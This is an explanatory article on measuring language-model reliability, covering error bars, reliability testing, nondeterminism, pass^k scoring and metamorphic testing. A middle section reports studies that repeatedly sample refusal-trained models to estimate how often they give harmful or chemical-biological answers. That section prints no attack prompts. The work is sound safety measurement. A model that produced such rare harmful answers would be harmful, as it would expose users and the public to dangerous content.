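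The usual formula can fail on small tests. If an assistant passes 30 out of 30 trials, the formula gives an error bar of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation of 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. Of the methods compared, only Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals, which use a different formula, were accurate at small sizes. For 30 passes out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

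An error bar also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for making the statistical model behind an evaluation explicit. NIST, the US standards agency that published it, explains the main distinction in *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars, which must also account for chance in the selection of test questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop needs to know generalized accuracy, since future customers won't send the test questions.

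Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method can give narrower error bars, but it needs more assumptions about the data.

### Why tests can't confirm ultra-high reliability

Aircraft controls need far lower failure rates than a refund desk. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to measure such low rates by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

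Butler and Finelli's result concerned conventional software, whose code engineers could read. They first treated the software as a black box, judging it only by its outputs, as testers must do with an opaque model. They then considered methods that use knowledge of the software's internal structure and concluded that these would also require impractical amounts of testing.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and each later one takes longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the debugging of a command-and-control system in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third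 of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should expect after a period with no failures at all. For someone with no other information about the system, they derived a simple formula:

chance of no failure during a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 1,000/2,000, or one half. The formula also applies to requests, so after 3,000 requests without an error, the shop has only an even chance that the next 3,000 will be free of errors too.

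A tester with good reasons to trust the system before the test could claim more, but a short test adds little to that initial belief. In one of their examples, the tester wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, the tester would essentially have to believe it before the test.

Much of what Durán calls reliability indicators would enter this calculation as initial belief, and Littlewood and Strigini show that some of it is weak evidence. Suppose a development method has produced eight successful systems out of eight. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the ninth system will succeed is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%, which is far too low to support a one-in-a-billion claim. Combining a good development record with a test without failures gives more confidence than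 either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

Testers can sometimes save time by running a system faster than it would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They regarded such cases as outside their subject, because flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second. A refund assistant is closer to the systems whose testing can be sped up, since the shop can run thousands of test requests at the same time.

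Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. The question then becomes whether engineers can trust the test setup and the test oracle. What testing can support depends on the system and the available evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

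The problem persists in conventional engineering. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) described expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent. If the shop's 300 clean trials were 30 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 10% instead of 1%. A similar problem arises if the shop has a second assistant check the first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Two assistants that each fail on 1% of requests may therefore both fail on more than 1 in 10,000.

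The test requests also have to resemble the requests the assistant gets in use. Suppose it gets every day-30 return wrong and everything else right, and day-30 returns make up 1 request in 500. More than half the time, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them, and the shop would record no failures. The true failure rate is 0.2%, well within the bound of 1%. But if day-30 returns rise to 1 request in 20 after Christmas, the failure rate rises to 5%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

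The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that test prompts approximate real use in format, style and difficulty, and that evaluators choose enough questions for adequate statistical power. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide what conclusions their scores support.

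The guidance also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. If the shop's scorer catches only 90% of failures and misses the rest at random, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.1%, slightly weaker than the 1% a perfect scorer would support. But if the scorer never recognises a certain kind of failure, running more trials will not reveal it.

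Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount. They write that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without a failure. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a month and its provider replaces the model every three months. Each version would produce at most 3,000 results, so even a perfect record could not support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. The shop could get more evidence by running extra tests, or by arguing that the new version is similar enough to the old one.

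### Estimating failures too rare to count

Very large services can regularly produce failures that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer and users send a million queries a day, the service will give one harmful answer a day on average. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 million trials without a harmful answer to support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

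*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The team sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models that developers had trained to refuse them. With one answer per request and no random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

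Requests with no observed failures can still have different probabilities of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses those probabilities to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of requests. The method estimates the probability of failure for each test request, transforms the ten highest estimates and fits a line to show how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. It assumes that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the highest failure probability.

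In an invented example, the worst request in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The value of −ln *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives the forecast:

| Number of requests | −ln *p* | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
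| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

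The method extends the range of a test, but only under the conditions the test covers. Jones and colleagues assumed that requests in deployment would come from the same distribution as the test requests, and did not study what happens when they don't. This assumption may fail when people trying to misuse a model adapt their prompts to it. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

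Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was a thousand times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. With this technique, called importance sampling, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

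In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model given extra training to write programs that securely compare two secret codes. A test of 2,000 runs typically finds no failures in either the original or the retrained model. When it finds none, the rule of three gives both models the same upper bound of 0.15% on their failure rate, so the test can't show whether the extra training helped.

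One method reverses the effect of the training until failures become common, measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the original model. In 37 of 41 tests, its estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 scored outputs, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, although it also needed a less demanding preliminary run without scoring. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

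All three methods need access to the model's internal activity or its full token probabilities, which customers of a closed service usually lack. The shop could still use the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues by sending each request many times and counting the failures. Sending 1,000 requests 100 times each would take 100,000 calls. The shop would also need to find ten requests that fail at least occasionally, because the method extrapolates from observed failures.

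## Experiments that repeat the same input

Anyone who can send requests to a model can measure its consistency directly, without access to its weights, by repeating a request and comparing the answers. To interpret the results, a tester needs to know why the same request can produce different answers. The tester can control some of the causes, but others depend on the company that runs the model.

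### Random sampling

The most obvious cause of variation between answers is that, at any temperature above zero, the software usually picks each token with a deliberate pseudo-random draw. One different token can change the rest of the answer.

Pseudo-random numbers come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore treat a sampled run as reproducible if the seed, weights, input text, settings and numerical conditions all stay the same. A shop that runs its own model could record the seed and replay a bad refund decision. Online services offer less control. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" behaviour.

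With agents, some causes of variation between runs lie outside the model, and setting a seed doesn't control them. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory, timeouts and live databases among them. If a warehouse worker logs the kettle's return between two runs, the agent receives different facts the second time, and a different decision may be correct. To repeat the input, a tester has to freeze the text the model receives and replace the live tools with recorded responses.

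### Rounding

Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, as they did when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models about split appeals. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The explanation begins with how computers store numbers. Models use floating-point numbers, which consist of a limited number of digits and an exponent that sets the scale. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total:

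```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to this number but has no digits left to record it, so it rounds the sum to 1e20 and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also wrote a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

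A language model does a huge number of additions for every token. Rounding differences in these additions are usually too small to change the text, but they can decide which token ranks first when two are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A slight change in rounding can put "butter" ahead, and the model then continues the recipe from that word.

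### Other people's requests

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way, so something must be changing the order. Many people blamed timing. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide work among many cores. If a GPU combined the cores' results in whatever order they finished, the total could change from run to run.

He tested this by having a GPU multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, and the results were identical down to the last bit. Some GPU programs produce results that depend on which core finishes first, but the calculations a language model typically uses to generate text don't.

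Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to batching instead. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and must add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4. A single core adds the first 4, gets 1,004, and rounds it to 1,000. The same happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If two cores share the work, the first adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, while the second adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Combining these gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips usually keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way.

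The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, processed together, gives the same outputs. But each customer controls only one of those requests. Someone who sends the same refund message at midnight and at noon may get different answers because more people were using the service at noon. Their requests change the batch size and therefore the rounding, though the content of their messages doesn't enter the customer's answer. He expects the same problem on other types of chip.

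To see how much this matters, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. The next token began his birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so answers can differ in wording without disagreeing about Feynman's life.

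Small differences can affect accuracy too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can change the rest of the reasoning. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy on the same test at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

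A tester who sends all the repeats within one quiet minute may see less variation than customers do over a week. Spreading the repeats across busy and quiet hours should give a more realistic result.

### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab solved this problem by making the calculations batch-invariant, which means that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, however many other requests the server is handling. For example, software that splits 1,000 items among several cores might normally choose the number of pieces based on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, and the last piece holds the remaining 232. With batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

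The drawback is that the fixed order isn't always the fastest. He timed 1,000 requests to a smaller model on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. He described the code as largely unoptimised.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS soon added the method to SGLang, a popular program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that if one request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, the server has to use the slower calculations for the whole batch. In one test, this cut the number of tokens generated per second by 56%.

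Two methods from November 2026 cause much less slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed without changing the arithmetic. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to response times, whereas batch-invariant calculations more than doubled them. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast calculations are already batch-invariant and that results vary because software switches between them as the batch changes. Fixing the few values that control the switching kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The two teams used different models and workloads, so their results don't show which method is faster.

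Model developers also have a reason to want reproducible answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to train the model, and training can collapse if the two programs round differently. Xin and colleagues found that a training run collapsed with standard software but stayed stable when they made the two programs match exactly. Reproducible answers may therefore become common as a by-product of better training software, but customers of a closed service will still have to wait for the provider to offer them.

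### Which tokens rounding affects

Comparing finished texts can show that rounding changed a model's output, but not much about when the model is vulnerable to such changes. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead. They ran questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 50 times each, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions. They did this with several open models on four types of chip, and compared probabilities only up to the point where any two runs diverged, so that the preceding text was always the same.

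In this experiment, rounding noise mattered mostly for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and was negligible near 0 or 1. About 90% of the recorded probabilities changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%.

The raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the difference comes from softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a small change in one token's score changes its probability *p* by approximately:

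change in *p* ≈ *p* × (1 − *p*) × change in score

The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If a token's score rises by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, and 80% becomes 81.6%. A probability of 99% rises only to 99.09%, because the token's score was already far above those of the other tokens.

For the refund request, the token for looking up the order has a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1.0, and the next most likely token has 0.202. A probability of 0.637 falls within the sensitive range, but rounding would be very unlikely to change the choice at temperature 0, because such a change requires a near tie, like the one between eggs and butter.

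Near ties between tokens are more likely to occur in long answers. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a single-word verdict would almost always stay the same, but a 1,000-token letter would change somewhere about 63% of the time. The amount of noise was similar across models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that some models' answers vary more than others', probably because their leading tokens are closer in probability or their answers are longer. They also propose using the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how likely an answer is to change, but they haven't tested this, and closed services don't always provide those probabilities.

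Fu and colleagues expect rounding to have a substantial effect at temperatures above zero too. This matters most to someone replaying a run with the same seed. If the seed produces a draw of 0.640 and rounding moves the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.642, the model looks up the order where it previously escalated. In ordinary use, without a fixed seed, the random draws probably cause far more variation than rounding. The experiments used only English questions and one GPU at a time. Models spread over several GPUs may have additional sources of noise.

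### Deterministic and still wrong

A batch-invariant model at temperature 0 always gives the same answer to exactly the same text, but that answer may be wrong. If its top-scoring response to a return request on day 30 is a refusal, everyone who sends that message will get one. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved this way on some of the contract questions from Zhang and colleagues.

Determinism also applies only to identical inputs. A customer who writes "refund my order please" may get a different decision from one who writes "refund order please".

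Determinism does make investigation easier. An auditor with the original input and the same version of the system can reproduce the refusal, and a newly failing regression test again means that something has changed.

### The argument for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues think making deterministic output the default would be harmful. In their view, a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and a tester who sees one fixed answer learns very little about that range.

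Joshi and colleagues give several examples of the drawbacks of making a model deterministic. A model may seem perfectly reliable on a standard prompt because its top answer is correct, even though it has a substantial chance of failing when the wording changes. Rare dangerous answers may appear only after many samples. Some methods of improving reasoning also need varied answers. In self-consistency, for instance, the model solves a problem several times by different routes and the software takes the most common answer, which doesn't help if every attempt is identical. They add that determinism makes an attack on a model easier to repeat once somebody has found it.

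Angell and colleagues strongly support the point about rare answers: by sampling repeatedly, they found many harmful answers that a single run without randomness had missed. Similarly, a test at temperature 0 would never show the denial that opens about one in fifty of the refund assistant's runs at temperature 1.0.

However, these are mostly arguments against looking only at the top-scoring answer, which deterministic arithmetic doesn't require. A tester can use batch-invariant calculations at temperature 1.0 with 1,000 different seeds, collect a wide range of answers and still replay any one of them exactly. Variation from rounding is also a poor guide to a model's uncertainty, because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

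Joshi and colleagues accept part of this reply. They separate three goals for repeated runs: getting identical bits, getting each possible answer as often in one set of runs as in the next, and getting answers with the same meaning. They consider identical bits extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but would prioritize the other two goals in general use.

The shop should test the assistant at the temperature customers will get. If that is 1.0, it should sample each request many times. If it is 0, customers who send that exact message won't get the one-in-fifty denial, but those who word it slightly differently may.

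### Counting successes over several attempts

A tester who has run each task several times can summarise the results in two quite different ways. The first is pass@k, the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in *k* attempts. The second is pass^k, the share that it solves on every one of *k* attempts. If a task has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

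chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success on all *k* attempts = *p*^*k*

Averaging these chances over all the tasks gives the expected pass@k and pass^k. With one attempt, the two measures are the same.

Two agents can both average a 90% success rate in different ways. Agent A always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task.

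| Attempts per task | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |

A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B, but running each task twice is enough to reveal a large difference. On 100 tasks, Agent A would fail the same 10 both times. Agent B would also fail about 10 each time, but it would fail only about one task in both runs.

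Which agent is better depends on what happens after a failure. If the agents write code and an automatic test can recognise a correct program, Agent B is better, because a few retries will solve nearly every task. Pass@k is the relevant measure in that setting. Even without a way to check answers, running Agent B three times on a yes-or-no question and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate from 90% to 97.2%, but the same procedure would not improve Agent A's.

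A refund desk is different, because each customer gets one answer and the shop may not notice a wrong one. If eight customers send the same request, Agent B has a 43% chance of handling all eight correctly. Agent A treats them all alike, and if the shop can work out which kinds of request it gets wrong, staff can handle those themselves.

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it can't solve many of the tasks. An agent that always solves the same 43% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 43%, just like Agent B, but it is much weaker. Publishing the single-attempt score alongside pass^k shows the difference.

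Testers often make more than *k* attempts. Suppose an agent solves a task on 5 of 6 attempts and the tester wants to estimate its chance of succeeding four times in a row. Six attempts contain 15 groups of four, and 5 of those groups leave out the failure, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

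A perfect score over a few attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent solves one task eight times out of eight, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 31%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A pass^8 score is therefore more informative about a whole set of tasks than about any one of them.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark that tests whether customer-service agents can help simulated customers by using a company's tools and following its policies. Consistency matters in this work because many customers bring the same problem. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it compares AI models, lists two of the benchmark's successors, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, as legacy evaluations. But pass^k is still used, both in new benchmarks and in broader scoring schemes such as the one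 Rabanser and colleagues developed for agents.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied pass^k to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts that cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

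The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The main score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled each prompt six times and gave the models no web search or code tools.

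They tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average family pass^4 was only 85.8%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model succeeds at least once. These five models could evidently answer the questions, but didn't do so every time.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. With only 136 families, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points for Astra's 92.4%, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

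Astra's two scores also show that its errors are concentrated in a few families. If it had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, like Agent B, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time, well below its actual score of 92.4%. This helps users of the model, because concentrated errors are easier to avoid than scattered ones.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, include a picture. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, with misjudging a position, direction or path making up 31% and miscounting objects 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A shop could reasonably supervise an assistant that reads typed messages less closely than one that inspects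 customers' photographs of damaged kettles.

The researchers chose the seeds for being difficult for models, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. To qualify, a question had to produce at least one error when five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried it four times in May and June 2026. Reviewers also looked for what the researchers call "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. A random sample of everyday questions would almost certainly give higher scores.

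Even with this selection, the exam is useful as a deliberate search for weak spots. Newer models still make mistakes on these questions, which shows that the weak spots have lasted. Future versions of the exam will probably have the same bias. In a public competition that runs until December 15, people submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to influence later versions.

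The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, as Faisal reports. The leading models scored higher than that on the full set of prompts. To compare reliability fairly, researchers would have to ask the same people all four versions of a question several times, and those people would probably remember their earlier answers.

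The exam covers only single questions, but occasional errors matter more in longer tasks. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors accumulate. A model that is 97% accurate at each step and cannot correct its mistakes would fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time.

Family pass^4 also combines two kinds of failure. A model can fail a family because it is inconsistent, answering the same prompt correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, or because it lacks robustness, always answering three versions correctly and always failing the other. Repeating a single prompt more times would expose only the inconsistency.

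## Experiments that change the input but not its meaning

Repeating a request measures consistency, but customers rarely send exactly the same text. To measure robustness, testers change the input in ways that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer stays the same.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who checks answers one at a time needs to know the right answer to every test question. Finding those answers takes a lot of work when there are thousands of questions, and is sometimes impossible. In 1998 the computer scientists T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to test ordinary software without them, in a report later posted online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Suppose a program squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 48,317 can still check that the program gives the same result for −48,317. If the results differ, the program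 has a fault.

Testers call the original input the source input and the altered one the follow-up input. The rule that links the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. Once someone has written the relation, software can apply it to as many inputs as the tester likes.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. According to *From Untestable to Testable*, 18% of the tests failed on average, and one relation failed up to 80% of the time. But when the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were genuine. False alarms can arise because a misspelling or paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, or because two different outputs are both acceptable. If the same share held for all the failures, the real failure rate would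 be about 11%.

### Five versions of one refund request

Suppose a customer sends the shop this message: "Order 4471, one kettle, unused. Delivered 3 March 2026, returned 2 April 2026. Can I have my money back?" A tester could make four follow-up versions.

| Change | Follow-up version | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I'd like a refund for the kettle in order 4471. It came on 3 March 2026, I returned it on 2 April 2026 and I never used it." | Same decision |
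| Reordered fields | The return date comes before the delivery date, and both keep their labels | Same decision |
| Date format | 2026-03-03 and 2026-04-02 | Same decision |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original plus "My sister has the same one in red." | Same decision, with no new conditions |

Testers need to choose these changes carefully, because a small edit can alter the meaning. If the tester wrote the return date as 02/04/2026, an American would read it as 4 February, before the kettle arrived, and a different decision might be reasonable. Mentioning the sister's red kettle doesn't affect the refund, but adding "I made one cup of tea with it" would, because the kettle would no longer be unused.

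Some relations allow the answer to change, but only in one direction. If the assistant approves this return, it should also approve the same return with a later delivery date of 10 March, because less time has passed.

To score a test, the tester first labels each reply as approve, refuse or neither, so two approvals in different words count as agreement. Some disagreement will occur by chance. If an assistant approves this request in 90% of runs, whatever the wording, then 18% of pairs of runs will disagree (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the wording matters. Running each version 20 times gives stronger evidence. If the assistant approves the original 18 times and the version with the new date format 9 times, chance is an unlikely explanation.

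The two dates are exactly 30 days apart, so the shop's policy requires a refund. An assistant that refused the refund in all five versions would still pass every test here, because the tests check only whether its answers agree, not whether they are correct.

### Punctuation and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, in ways most people would barely notice, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after labels like "Answer". They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats and tried 10 random formats on each of 53 tasks.

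Sclar and colleagues defined the spread as the highest score minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across models and settings, but it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. With GPT-3.5, they searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points. To limit computation, their method tests formats on small batches of questions. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

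Format also affected comparisons between models. The 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 were compared across formats. When one led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on one format is therefore weak evidence of which model is better in general.

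*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

### New names and numbers in old mathematics problems

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems, so developers may have trained models on its questions by accident. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

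Scores varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem caused the largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

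Other researchers have since challenged much of this. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original questions and between about 91% and 98% on the new versions, which is well within the expected range.

Changing the numbers in a problem may also make it harder. In the paper's own example, the original question involved 62 toys, but the template drew a number between 100 and 500. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models, all fairly small and older, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. After they allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in 4 of those 8.

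The irrelevant details have a similar problem. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new questions with distracting details, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released theirs. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the details to be irrelevant. One rejected detail gave last month's sale price as well as the current one, so a sensible reader might have used either. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. On the 117 that remained, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. A sample this small could easily miss a small real drop, but not one as large as GPT-4o's original fall from 94.9% to 63.0%.

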